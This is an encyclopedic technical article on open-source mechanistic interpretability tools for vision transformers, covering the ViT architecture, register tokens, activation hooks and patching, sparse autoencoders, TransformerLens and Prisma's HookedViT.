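# Open-source libraries for mechanistic interpretability of vision transformers

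## How a vision transformer processes an image and what an interpretability library adds

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine learning that explains neural networks by reading and changing their activations, the intermediate numbers computed between input and output. A vision transformer (ViT) is similar to the networks behind modern language models but takes an image instead of text. It cuts the image into squares, turns each square into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers with the same design. Ordinary code for running a ViT returns the final output and keeps few of the activations. Open-source interpretability libraries name these activations and let researchers read, store and change them.

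### One image through ViT-B/32

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the architecture and deliberately changed the standard text transformer as little as they could. In the name ViT-B/32, "B" stands for the Base size and 32 for the side of a patch in pixels. An image of height H and width W contains N = HW/P² patches of side P, so a 224 × 224 image gives a 7 × 7 grid of 49. Each patch holds 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers, and one learned linear map turns them into a vector of 768. That vector is a patch token. (Some vision papers say "spatial token".)

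The model places another learned vector, the class token (CLS), before the patch tokens, at position 0. The class token starts out identical for every image, so all its information about the image must come from the other tokens. Its final state usually serves as the summary of the image. The sequence now has 50 tokens, and the model adds a learned position embedding to each. These embeddings carry no information about two-dimensional layout at the start of training, so the model has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

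The 50 vectors then go through 12 layers. Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small two-layer network called an MLP, which works on every token separately. Write z for the table of 50 vectors, LN for layer normalisation (a rescaling of each vector) and MSA for multi-head self-attention. Layer ℓ computes

$$\mathbf{z}'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})) + \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}$$

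$$\mathbf{z}_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_\ell)) + \mathbf{z}'_\ell$$

The additions at the end of each line matter a great deal to interpretability. Neither step overwrites a token's vector. Each one adds its output to what was there, and researchers call the running sum at each token position the residual stream. The state of CLS after layer 12 is its starting vector plus 24 additions, 12 from attention and 12 from MLPs, which means that a researcher can take the sum apart and ask what any one of them contributed. (CLIP's version of the model, described below, also normalises the embeddings once before the first layer.)

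Each attention step consists of 12 heads running in parallel. For every token, a head computes weights, summing to one, that determine how much it takes from each of the 50 tokens. Together, these weights form the head's attention pattern, a 50 × 50 table whose first row shows which tokens CLS draws on. One image produces 144 such tables. In a GPT-style language model, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so half the table is empty, but a ViT has no such restriction. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025), which presents a library for vision models, describes language and vision transformers as sharing a "decoder-only" architecture. The standard ViT is in fact an encoder, and anyone who ports code from a language library has to account for this difference.

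Smaller patches make attention patterns much larger. ViT-B/16 has the same 12 layers, 12 heads and 768 dimensions as ViT-B/32, but its patches are half as wide, so the same image yields a 14 × 14 grid and 197 tokens with CLS. Each attention pattern grows from 2,500 entries to 38,809. Joseph and colleagues trained one of their small demonstration models with 32-pixel patches because the patterns at 16 pixels were too large for their browser-based viewer to draw easily.

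### Patch tokens that stop describing their patch

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that in large models with long training, a few tokens stop describing their own image patches as they pass through the layers. They worked mainly with DINOv2, a ViT that learns from images without labels. Most of its patch tokens had a norm (vector length) below 100 at the output, while 2.37% exceeded 150. These outliers corresponded to patches that looked much like their neighbours, often plain background.

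The team then trained simple linear models to test what information the outliers contained. A linear model predicted a token's position in the image correctly for 41.7% of normal tokens and 22.8% of outliers. Outliers were more useful for classifying the whole image. A classifier for aircraft types that used one randomly chosen token per image reached 79.1% accuracy with outliers and 17.1% with normal patch tokens. The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, accuracy was 69.0% with outliers and 65.8% with normal tokens. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses redundant patches as working space for global information.

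Their remedy was to provide that space with register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image and that the model discards at the output. One register removed the visible artifacts, but the team used four in most experiments, and *ViT-5* (2026), a redesign of the architecture, includes four by default. It is less clear what registers hold. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds them to already trained models without further training. It also reports that a single constructed token reproduces much of what four trained registers contribute to the other tokens (cosine similarity 0.834, where 1 means the same direction), and suggests that the main job of registers may therefore be to hold large activations. This measurement comes from the last attention layer of one model and does not rule out a larger role in storing and processing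 global information.

Under either account, analysis code that treats everything after position 0 as image patches will count registers as patches in models that have them. In some models without registers, it will treat a few tokens as carrying local information when they do not.

### How the models learn and what comes out

A language model's final matrix has one row for each entry in its vocabulary and produces a score for every possible next word or word fragment. A vision transformer's final layer and output depend on how it was trained.

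- A supervised ViT learns from labelled images, and a classification head on the final CLS state outputs one score per class, for instance 1,000 scores for the classes of ImageNet.
- CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that an image and its own caption receive similar vectors and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones; the image side of its ViT-B/32 outputs a single vector of 512 numbers.
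- DINO, from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trains a student network on crops of unlabelled images to match a teacher whose weights are a moving average of the student's own, and what users keep is the resulting feature vectors.
- Video transformers differ among themselves: Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *ViViT*, trained theirs on labelled clips to output scores over video classes, while V-JEPA, the subject of *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), learns to predict the representations of hidden parts of a clip and outputs one vector per token.

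None of these models outputs words. One reason is that text comes from a finite list of tokens, whereas a patch can be any arrangement of pixel values, so there is no dictionary of patches to score. The other is that none of the models is trained to predict the next word. CLIP's vocabulary of 49,152 word fragments belongs to its text encoder. To classify an image with CLIP, a user writes a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." for each class, encodes the sentences and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's. During DINO's training, an added head turns each output into probabilities over K dimensions, which resemble a vocabulary, but nobody has named those dimensions. The supervised ViT is the closest to a language model because it has a fixed list of human-readable labels.

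Video models pose another problem for the tools because their attention patterns are large. Each V-JEPA token represents a "tubelet", a block of 16 × 16 pixels spanning two frames, and *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) keeps that size. A clip of 16 frames at 224 × 224 pixels therefore produces 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 tokens, and each head's attention pattern has nearly 2.5 million entries. V-JEPA also has no obvious summary vector. On the action dataset Kinetics-400, a classifier trained on the average of the token outputs reached 56.7% accuracy, while pooling them with a small trained attention layer raised this to 73.7%. To study which class such a model predicts, a researcher first has to add a component that makes those predictions.

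### Hooks and caches

A hook point is a named place in the forward pass, the computation that runs from input to output. The user supplies a function, and each time the computation reaches that place the library calls the function with the current activation. Whatever the function returns travels on to the next step. In pseudocode:

```
cache = {}

def save(activation, name):
    cache[name] = copy(activation)              # read it and store it
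    return activation                           # pass it on unchanged

def swap_cls(activation, name):
    row(activation, 0) = row(cache[name], 0)    # token 0 is CLS
    return activation                           # pass on the altered version

point = "residual stream after layer 6"

run(model, image_a, hooks = {point: save})
output = run(model, image_b, hooks = {point: swap_cls})
```

The first run stores the 50 × 768 table of activations after layer 6 for image A. The second run processes image B through layer 6, replaces B's class token with A's, and continues through layers 7 to 12. The stored activations are called an activation cache. A full cache holds the activations from every hook point in one forward pass, each labeled with its hook point's name.

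PyTorch, the software framework in which most of these models run, has its own hooks, so researchers can work without an interpretability library. However, these hooks attach to modules, the blocks into which developers divide a model's code, and these may not match the quantities a researcher wants. For example, an attention module often computes its attention pattern internally without returning it. Module names also differ between models. An interpretability library exposes the useful intermediate quantities and gives them the same names in every model it supports, as Prisma does for image models.

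### Ablation, patching and the logit lens

With hooks in place, the standard experiments take only a few lines of code each. Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists zero ablation, which replaces the activation with zeros; mean ablation, which uses its average over many inputs; random ablation, which uses random values; and resample ablation, which uses its value from another input. The choice of replacement can change the result. A vector of zeros may be unlike anything the later layers received in training, so a large drop in accuracy could reflect the unfamiliar replacement as much as the lost information.

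*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting activations in one run with cached activations from a run on a different input, as in the pseudocode above. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with two prompts for a language model, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experiment takes three forward passes, one on each prompt and a third on the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves toward "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the change in this context.

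An image version might use photographs of a cat and a dog in the same pose, and measure the score for "cat" as activations from the cat image replace those in the dog run. The user has to judge how much to replace. Swapping all 50 tokens of ViT-B/32's residual stream after layer 6 is uninformative, because the later layers receive nothing else and the output becomes that of the cat image. Researchers therefore patch one token or one head at a time and sweep over the options. Patching each token at each layer takes 12 × 50 = 600 runs on ViT-B/32 and 12 × 197 = 2,364 on ViT-B/16.

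If replacing a token leaves the output unchanged, that token may still hold relevant information, because the model may hold the same information in several tokens. Replacing any single copy will then change little, even though each copy matters. This redundancy seems especially likely in images, where one object usually covers many patches. *PatchLens* does not account for it when it interprets an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

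The logit lens applies a model's final output layer to an activation from the middle of the network, skipping the layers in between. It involves no intervention on the model's activations. "Logits" are the raw scores that the output layer produces. For a supervised ViT, one can pass the CLS state after layer 6 through the final normalisation and the classification head to see which of the 1,000 classes scores highest at that depth. CLIP also requires its projection to 512 dimensions and a set of text vectors for comparison. DINO has no named classes to read out unless someone trains a classifier for it. In each case the output layer was trained on final states, so an unclear result from layer 3 can mean either that the information is absent or that it has a different form there.

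### Sparse autoencoders

The 768 numbers in a residual-stream vector rarely have clear individual meanings. The usual explanation is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so each number contributes to representing many features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network designed to isolate these features. It rebuilds an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

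Let x be the activation, with d entries, and let n be the size of the dictionary, typically many times d. In the common version with a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, the encoder and decoder are

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$$

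and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

Here z is a list of n activation strengths, most of them zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction for one of them. A latent is one entry of z together with its direction. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the strengths, which pushes the network to use few latents. λ sets the weight of this penalty.

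What researchers want to limit is the number of active latents, and the sum of their strengths is only a stand-in for it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out a side effect: the penalty shrinks every active latent toward zero, including the ones that ought to be strong. The Top-K SAE avoids this by keeping the K largest entries and setting the rest to zero,

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}))$$

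after which the squared error alone serves as the loss. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes the result as selecting K vectors out of n and using their weighted sum to reconstruct the input. The user sets the sparsity directly, at the price of granting every token the same allowance, whether it covers a blank wall or a crowded street.

A transcoder has the same parts and a different target. It receives the input of a layer, usually an MLP, and learns to predict that layer's output:

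$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2$$

plus a sparsity penalty or the Top-K rule. An SAE describes what a vector contains at one place in the network. A transcoder approximates a step of the computation, so that a researcher can put it in the layer's place and follow which input features lead to which outputs.

### Scoring a dictionary

Three measures recur in the literature on SAEs. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token; for a Top-K SAE it is at most K. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the spread of the activations around their mean x̄:

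$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}{\sum \lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}$$

There is a tradeoff between accurate reconstruction and sparsity. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that can use thousands of latents per token can reconstruct almost any activation, but a human reader would learn very little from it.

Explained variance also treats all errors of the same size alike, although the model may depend on some directions far more than on others. The third measure therefore puts the reconstruction back into the model and looks at the effect on its predictions. Cross-entropy (CE) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so lower is better. The share of cross-entropy recovered is

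$$\text{CE recovered} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{zeroing}} - \text{CE}_{\text{reconstruction}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zeroing}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

where "zeroing" means a run with the activation set to zero. A value of 0% says that the reconstruction is no better than zeros, and 100% that the model does exactly as well with it as with the real activation.

The formula can give more than 100% because the original loss is not necessarily the lowest the model could achieve on the test images. If the reconstruction leaves out part of the activation that was pushing the model toward wrong answers, the loss falls below the original and the numerator exceeds the denominator. For an SAE that Joseph and colleagues trained on layer 7 (counting from 0) of a DINO model, the loss was 1.8854 originally, 1.8694 with the reconstruction and 7.1694 with zeroing, which gives 5.3000/5.2840, or 100.3%.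 They suggest that the SAE may remove noise, but say that the precise mechanism is unclear.

The percentage can mislead when zeroing does little harm, because the denominator is then tiny. If zeroing a layer's output raises the loss by only 0.010, a reconstruction that lowers the original loss by 0.002 scores 120%, even though the improvement is negligible. It is safer to look at the three losses themselves. For comparison, a model that gives all 1,000 ImageNet classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of ln 1000, about 6.908. For CLIP and DINO, the losses also depend on the classifier the researcher attached, since neither model comes with its own class scores.

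## Before 2024: a standard library for language models, separate scripts for image models

Neel Nanda released TransformerLens in 2022, originally as EasyTransformer. It gave language model researchers a single set of hooks and caches that worked on dozens of models. Researchers who studied image models had no equivalent until 2024 and mostly wrote their own code for each model.

### One class for every language model

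GPT-style models share a basic design but differ in details, such as how they encode a token's position. In TransformerLens' *Getting Started*, Nanda says his main design decision was to write one implementation that could cover all these variants. When a user calls `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained` with a model's name, the library reads the original model's configuration, converts its weights to fit this implementation, and returns a model with hook points already in place.

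Each hook point has the same name in GPT-2 and every other model the library supports. For example, `blocks.6.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream as it enters block 6 (counting from 0), and `blocks.6.attn.hook_pattern` holds that block's attention patterns.

Nanda wanted as little delay as possible between thinking of an experiment and seeing its result. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, he works through several short experiments on GPT-2 Small. One call, `run_with_cache`, stores all the activations for a 33-token sentence, including a 12 × 33 × 33 block of attention patterns for the first layer. A hook function of a few lines then sets the value vectors of one head in that layer to zero, which raises the model's loss on the sentence from 3.999 to 4.117.

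Nanda's longer example is activation patching. In the clean prompt, John and Mary have gone to a store, and Mary gives some milk to someone. The prompt ends just before the recipient's name, which should be "John". In the corrupted prompt, John gives the milk, so the answer is "Mary". Nanda measures the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary", which is 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one. At each layer and token position in turn, he restores the clean residual-stream vector and records how much of the gap this closes. In the early layers, only the second subject's token matters, since it is the only word that differs between the prompts. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the final token, where the model makes its prediction.

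The only part of that loop specific to GPT-2 Small is the model's name. The fixed hook names also let a user select many hook points at once. Nanda looks for induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, by attaching one function to every hook point whose name ends in "pattern" and scoring all the heads in a single run.

### What the common class cost

The shared code became hard to read because it had to support many slightly different models, so Nanda recommended that newcomers start with a separate, cleaner implementation of GPT-2. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) calls adding new models the biggest pain point of the first two major versions. Someone had to map each new architecture into the common class by hand, and any difference from the original could cause bugs. Support lagged behind the models people wanted to study. When version 2.0 came out,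 the library covered roughly two dozen model families.

Some differences from the original were deliberate. By default, the library simplified the weights as it loaded them. Layer normalisation, for instance, rescales a vector to x̂, multiplies it by learned numbers γ and adds learned numbers β. If a linear layer with weights W and bias b comes next, the two steps can be merged:

$$W(\gamma \odot \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \beta) + \mathbf{b} = (W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma))\,\hat{\mathbf{x}} + (W\beta + \mathbf{b})$$

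The library also centred the weights that write to the residual stream, which removes a component that layer normalisation would discard anyway. The model's predicted probabilities stay the same, up to rounding, but its activations change. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original model's residual stream may therefore fit the converted model badly.

Version 3.0, released in April 2026, replaced this design. It keeps the original model's code and attaches hooks to it through an architecture adapter. NNsight, a separate library, also works on the original model.

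The old class was of little direct use for images. It took a string or a list of integer tokens as input, returned a score for every vocabulary entry, and computed its loss on the next token. Each token could attend only to itself and earlier tokens. An image model needs a different input, output, loss and attention pattern, although most of the code between input and output could stay the same.

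### Pictures of what a model looks at

Interpretability research on image models predates TransformerLens, but much of its software was written for convolutional networks. These networks slide small learned filters across an image and have no attention heads or class token. One common technique, feature visualization, starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen neuron responds strongly. The resulting picture suggests what the neuron detects. Attribution starts from a real image and estimates how much each region contributed to the prediction.

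Chefer, Gur and Wolf extended attribution to transformers in 2021. According to *VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the method gives every attention head in every layer a relevance score and propagates these scores through the network to produce a heatmap for one class. The software needs a rule for propagating relevance backward through each operation. The machine-learning library Towhee has an attention layer with such rules for the output projection, the product of attention weights and values, the softmax, and the product of queries and keys. Ordinary attention code has no such rules, so users had to load the model into a rewritten class. TransformerLens required the same kind of work, but this class supported only one method.

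A heatmap also doesn't show the causal role of individual model components. It can mark the patches with a dog's face as relevant, but to learn whether head 5 in layer 8 carries that information to the class token, a researcher has to change the head's output and measure the effect. Before 2024, doing this in a vision transformer usually meant writing PyTorch hooks by hand.

### The same attention layer in three libraries

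Most open vision transformers came from one of three libraries: timm (Ross Wightman's collection of image models), OpenCLIP (an open-source implementation of CLIP) and Transformers (Hugging Face's general model library). In all three, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector, compares queries with keys to get the attention weights, and uses these weights to average the values. Each library organises the code for these steps differently.

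| | timm | OpenCLIP | Hugging Face Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value weights | one linear layer, `qkv` | one bare parameter, `in_proj_weight` | three linear layers, `query`, `key` and `value` |
| Attention weights | not returned | not returned (`need_weights=False`) | returned if the user sets `output_attentions=True` |
| What a hook on the attention module receives | a tensor | a pair whose second entry is empty | a tuple of one or two tensors |

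To read the keys in one layer of a ViT-B model, a researcher would hook a different module in Hugging Face's library than in timm. In Hugging Face's layout, which appears in code hosted on Hugging Face and in a Ruby port on RubyDoc.info, the `key` module outputs 768 numbers per token. timm has no such module. In a copy of its code on Hugging Face, a single layer outputs 2,304 numbers per token, and the keys are the middle third. Hugging Face converted its ViT weights from timm, so the two libraries can hold the same weights under different names.

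OpenCLIP is harder to work with. It adapts parts of OpenAI's original CLIP code, which uses PyTorch's built-in attention module. The module stores the query, key and value weights in a single tensor rather than a layer, so researchers can't attach a hook to that tensor. To get the queries, keys or values, they have to capture the module's input and multiply it by the corresponding rows of the tensor. Setting `need_weights=True` returns the attention weights, but PyTorch averages them over the heads by default.

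Some failures produce an error message, as usually happens when a function that expects a tensor receives a tuple. Others are silent. For example, timm's attention layer can compute its result in two ways, both visible in Minerva, a library whose code closely follows timm's. The slower way computes the attention weights explicitly and passes them through a module called `attn_drop`, where a hook can record them. The faster way passes queries, keys and values to a single fused PyTorch operation that returns only the final result. `attn_drop` then never runs, so the hook never fires and the script finishes with an empty list.

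Codebases also differ in how they order an activation's axes. In timm, the first axis is the image's place in the batch and the second is the token, so `x[:, 0]` selects the class token of every image. OpenAI's CLIP code puts the token axis first inside its transformer, so the same expression selects every token of the first image. That result can still have a plausible shape, so the analysis can run on the wrong vectors without raising an error.

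None of this is difficult for someone who works with one model and knows its code. It gets harder with a second model, and developers often responded by making their own copies of the model code. MMSelfSup, a toolkit for training image models without labels, has a rewritten version of CLIP's block with a `return_attention` switch. Keras' *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, a tutorial on probing these models, has its own repository of implementations and downloads its own set of model weights. Hugging Face was the most convenient of the three for looking at attention, but its switch only returned the attention weights. Researchers who wanted to replace those weights had to write the code themselves.

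### VL-InterpreT: attention on display

Dedicated tools for models that combine images and text appeared somewhat earlier. Aflalo and colleagues, from Intel Labs and Microsoft, built VL-InterpreT, an interactive viewer for such models. The user first runs a model on a set of examples (Aflalo and colleagues used 100) and saves its attention weights and hidden states, which the viewer then loads.

Because text and image tokens share one sequence, each attention pattern has four parts: text to text, image to image, text to image, and image to text. The viewer draws any of these as a heatmap and summarises all heads in a grid. Users can add their own measures to the grid, and Aflalo and colleagues added one that compares a head's heatmap for a word referring to a person with the outline of that person in the image. The average correlation was below 0.1 in early layers and above 0.5 in middle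 and later ones, and one head in layer 8 matched the outlines particularly well.

This helps find candidates, but it cannot show that the head affects the model's answers. The same problem affects Aflalo and colleagues' account of the model's mistakes. Asked about the colour of an outfit, the model answered "white", and the heatmap was strongest on white feathers instead of the maroon dress. Attention to the feathers may have caused the error, but testing this would require redirecting the attention and seeing whether the answer changes. A later version of the tool could run a live model and let users edit the image or the text, but Aflalo and colleagues describe no way to edit an activation. *LVLM-Interpret* (2024), a later viewer for larger models, combines attention displays with relevance maps and a form of causal interpretation.

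### Causal tracing in BLIP

In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Palit, Pandey and colleagues edited activations in one multimodal model, BLIP. They wrote that existing causal tools remained unusable for multimodal models because adapting them required considerable architectural changes, which they then made for BLIP.

They started from causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues had used to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. In the language version, the researcher runs the model on a sentence, runs it again with noise added to the embeddings of the sentence's subject, and then repeats the noisy run, each time restoring one hidden state to its value from the normal run.

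BLIP has three parts where GPT-2 has one. An image encoder turns the picture into 577 vectors. A question encoder processes the question and draws on those vectors through cross-attention, in which text tokens take information from image tokens. An answer decoder then writes the answer. Palit and colleagues moved the noise from the words to the picture. They left the question intact and multiplied all 577 image vectors by random noise with mean 1 and an adjustable standard deviation ν. They then restored the state of one token at one layer in the question encoder, and did the same in the answer decoder. For layer L and token T the score is

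$$\Gamma_{L,T} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where p is the probability of the correct answer. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 that it fully restored the original probability.

The team took its test questions from COCO-QA, a dataset of photographs and questions with one-word answers. BLIP correctly answered 80.23% of questions about colour, 26.30% about location and 3.27% about counting. The counting score is so low partly because BLIP tends to write numbers as digits, while the dataset has them as words. The team therefore traced only colour questions. They tried values of ν from 0.1 to 30 and chose 5, because recovery is trivial with very weak noise and impossible with very strong noise. They could not explain why the average score did not fall steadily as the noise grew.

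On average over 200 examples, the only layers with a large effect were the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three in the decoder. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may process image and text separately until the end, or that the final layers may override earlier ones that also matter.

The experiment cannot easily separate these, but the second is plausible because BLIP's question encoder uses the image vectors at every layer. A state restored at layer 3 therefore passes through eight more layers, each of which can draw on the corrupted image again. An early state could matter a good deal in normal operation and still score close to zero. In GPT-2 the noise enters only once, at the input, so the results mean different things in the two models even though the method is broadly the same.

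The tool also did not intervene inside the vision transformer, because it added noise after the image encoder had finished and patched only the two text components. The team planned versions for other models. Researchers can now use more general software for this kind of work, such as the library for several current vision-language models that Neo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present in *Spectra*.

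Prisma replaced the separate scripts for image encoders. Its first numbered release, 0.1.0, contained only a simple ViT implementation. In the release notes, reproduced on Safety's *Vit-prisma* page, the developers called it a snapshot before they rebuilt the library as a vision counterpart to HookedTransformer. They planned to add full hook management and activation caching in the next version.

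## Carrying the hook interface over to image models: Prisma's HookedViT, 2024

In early 2024, Joseph introduced Prisma, a library that builds on TransformerLens, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (2024). Its main class, HookedViT, applies the design of HookedTransformer to vision transformers. At launch it supported timm's standard ViTs, a small version of CLIP called TinyCLIP, a video vision transformer and some tiny models that Prisma's contributors had trained.

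Besides adding new input and output stages, the team had to remove the mask that stops a language model's tokens from attending to later ones. This takes very little code, but it means that an edit to any patch in a ViT can reach every other token one layer later, whereas an edit to token 20 in GPT-2 can never affect token 10. Joseph warns that it can be unclear which way information is flowing in a ViT.

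### From a model's name to a HookedViT

In 2024, users loaded ViT-B/32 by its timm name, with `HookedViT.from_pretrained("vit_base_patch32_224")`. Later versions have `load_hooked_model`, and a prefix in the model name marks where the weights come from. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a circuit-discovery paper that builds on Prisma, lists one of its models as `open-clip:laion/CLIP-ViT-B-32-DataComp.XL-s13B-b90K`.

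Prisma looks up the model's name in a registry and gets a configuration with the patch size, the number of layers and heads, the width, and the type of output. Some of the settings are easy to get wrong. Layer normalisation adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which is 10⁻⁶ in timm's ViTs, 10⁻¹² in Hugging Face's and 10⁻⁵ in OpenCLIP's. OpenAI's CLIP models use a quick approximation of GELU in their MLPs, x·σ(1.702x), where σ is the logistic function, while many models trained by the OpenCLIP project use GELU itself. The two functions differ by at most about 0.02, so a model with the wrong one runs without an error but produces slightly wrong activations in every layer.

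The next step is to convert the weights. For ViT-B, the converter cuts timm's combined `qkv` matrix into 36 pieces of 64 rows, three for each of the 12 heads. OpenCLIP's `in_proj_weight` needs the same cuts, while Hugging Face's separate matrices only need cutting into heads. The matrix that follows attention also splits into 12 pieces, so that the output of the attention step at token i becomes

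$$\mathrm{attn}_i = \sum_{h=0}^{11} \mathbf{z}_{i,h}\, W_O^{h} + \mathbf{b}_O$$

For each attention head, z is the average of the head's value vectors, weighted by its attention pattern. It has 64 entries per token, and the head's piece of the output matrix turns them into 768 numbers that are added to the residual stream. timm does the same calculation for all 12 heads in a single matrix multiplication, so it never produces each head's contribution separately.

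Prisma's tests check a conversion by running the same image through the original model and the HookedViT and comparing the outputs, which should agree up to rounding. This catches errors such as a transposed matrix or a missing bias, but it can miss differences that don't affect the output. If the converter numbered the heads in a different order, for example, the outputs would still match, but "head 4" would refer to a different head than in the original code. Merging layer-norm weights into the next layer, an option HookedViT adopted from TransformerLens, also changes the activations but not the prediction.

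### Hook names

A hook point's name is its path through the code. The model keeps its layers in a list called `blocks`. Each layer has an attention module `attn`, which contains `hook_z`, so the full name in the last layer is `blocks.11.attn.hook_z`.

As in TransformerLens, `run_with_cache` returns the model's output and the cache, and `run_with_hooks` takes pairs of a hook name and a user's function. Both attach their functions for a single run and then remove them, which is useful because a PyTorch hook left in place by mistake changes every later run in the session.

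| Hook name | Content for one image in ViT-B/32 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| `hook_embed` | patch vectors from the linear patch map | TransformerLens name, new content |
| `hook_pos_embed` | position embeddings, 50 × 768 | TransformerLens name, new content |
| `hook_ln_pre` | embeddings after CLIP's extra early layer norm, 50 × 768 | new for images, CLIP-style models only |
| `blocks.L.hook_resid_pre` | residual stream entering layer L, 50 × 768 | TransformerLens |
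| `blocks.L.attn.hook_q`, `hook_k`, `hook_v` | queries, keys and values, each 50 × 12 × 64 | TransformerLens |
| `blocks.L.attn.hook_attn_scores` | attention before the softmax, 12 × 50 × 50 | TransformerLens |
| `blocks.L.attn.hook_pattern` | attention after the softmax, 12 × 50 × 50 | TransformerLens |
| `blocks.L.attn.hook_z` | each head's weighted average of values, 50 × 12 × 64 | TransformerLens |
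| `blocks.L.hook_attn_out` | sum over the heads, 50 × 768 | TransformerLens |
| `blocks.L.hook_resid_mid` | residual stream between attention and MLP, 50 × 768 | TransformerLens |
| `blocks.L.mlp.hook_post` | MLP neurons after their activation function, 50 × 3,072 | TransformerLens |
| `blocks.L.hook_mlp_out` | output of the MLP, 50 × 768 | TransformerLens |
| `blocks.L.hook_resid_post` | residual stream leaving layer L, 50 × 768 | TransformerLens |

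The actual tensors also have a batch axis, which comes first. The hook names also appear in the file names of Prisma's sparse autoencoders on Hugging Face, where strings such as `layer-11-hook_resid_post` and `layer-10-hook_mlp_out` identify the activations each autoencoder reads.

HookedViT replaces a language model's `unembed` module with a `head`, which holds a supervised ViT's classification layer or CLIP's final projection. The loaded model's `hook_dict` lists every hook point by name and is the safest reference for the installed version.

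A full cache takes very little memory for a small image model. The 144 attention patterns of ViT-B/32 take up 1.4 megabytes at four bytes per number. For a video encoder with 1,568 tokens, 24 layers and 16 heads per layer, the patterns alone take 3.8 gigabytes per clip, and the scores before the softmax take another 3.8. To limit memory use, the user can pass a `names_filter` to `run_with_cache` so that it stores only the activations an experiment needs.

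### Finding a patch among the tokens

The attention viewer and the table above identify tokens by number, while researchers think in terms of places in the picture. With CLS at position 0 and the patches following row by row from the top left, the conversion is

$$\text{index} = 1 + \text{row} \times \text{width} + \text{column}$$

where width is the number of patches in a row and all counts start at 0. On the 7 × 7 grid of ViT-B/32, row 3 and column 5 give 1 + 21 + 5 = 27. To go back, subtract 1 and divide by 7: 26 is three full rows with 5 left over.

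This location is in the image the model received, which may not be the whole photograph. If preprocessing scales the shorter side of a 640 × 480 photo to 224 pixels and then crops the central square, it removes 80 original pixels from the left and 80 from the right. Token 27 then covers the original pixels from about 423 to 491 across and 206 to 274 down. Someone who drew the 7 × 7 grid over the uncropped photo would place the token at 457 to 549 across, and could label a patch as the dog's ear when it contained the background next to the ear.

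Other encoders need other formulas, as the following examples for the same row and column show.

| Encoder | Tokens | Formula | Row 3, column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 224 pixels | 50 | 1 + 7 × row + column | 27 |
| ViT-B/16, 224 pixels | 197 | 1 + 14 × row + column | 48 |
| DINOv2 with four registers, patch size 14, 224 pixels | 261 | 5 + 16 × row + column | 58 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (a relative of CLIP without CLS), 224 pixels | 196 | 14 × row + column | 47 |
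| V-JEPA, 16 frames at 224 pixels | 1,568 | 196 × time + 14 × row + column | 439 at time step 2 |

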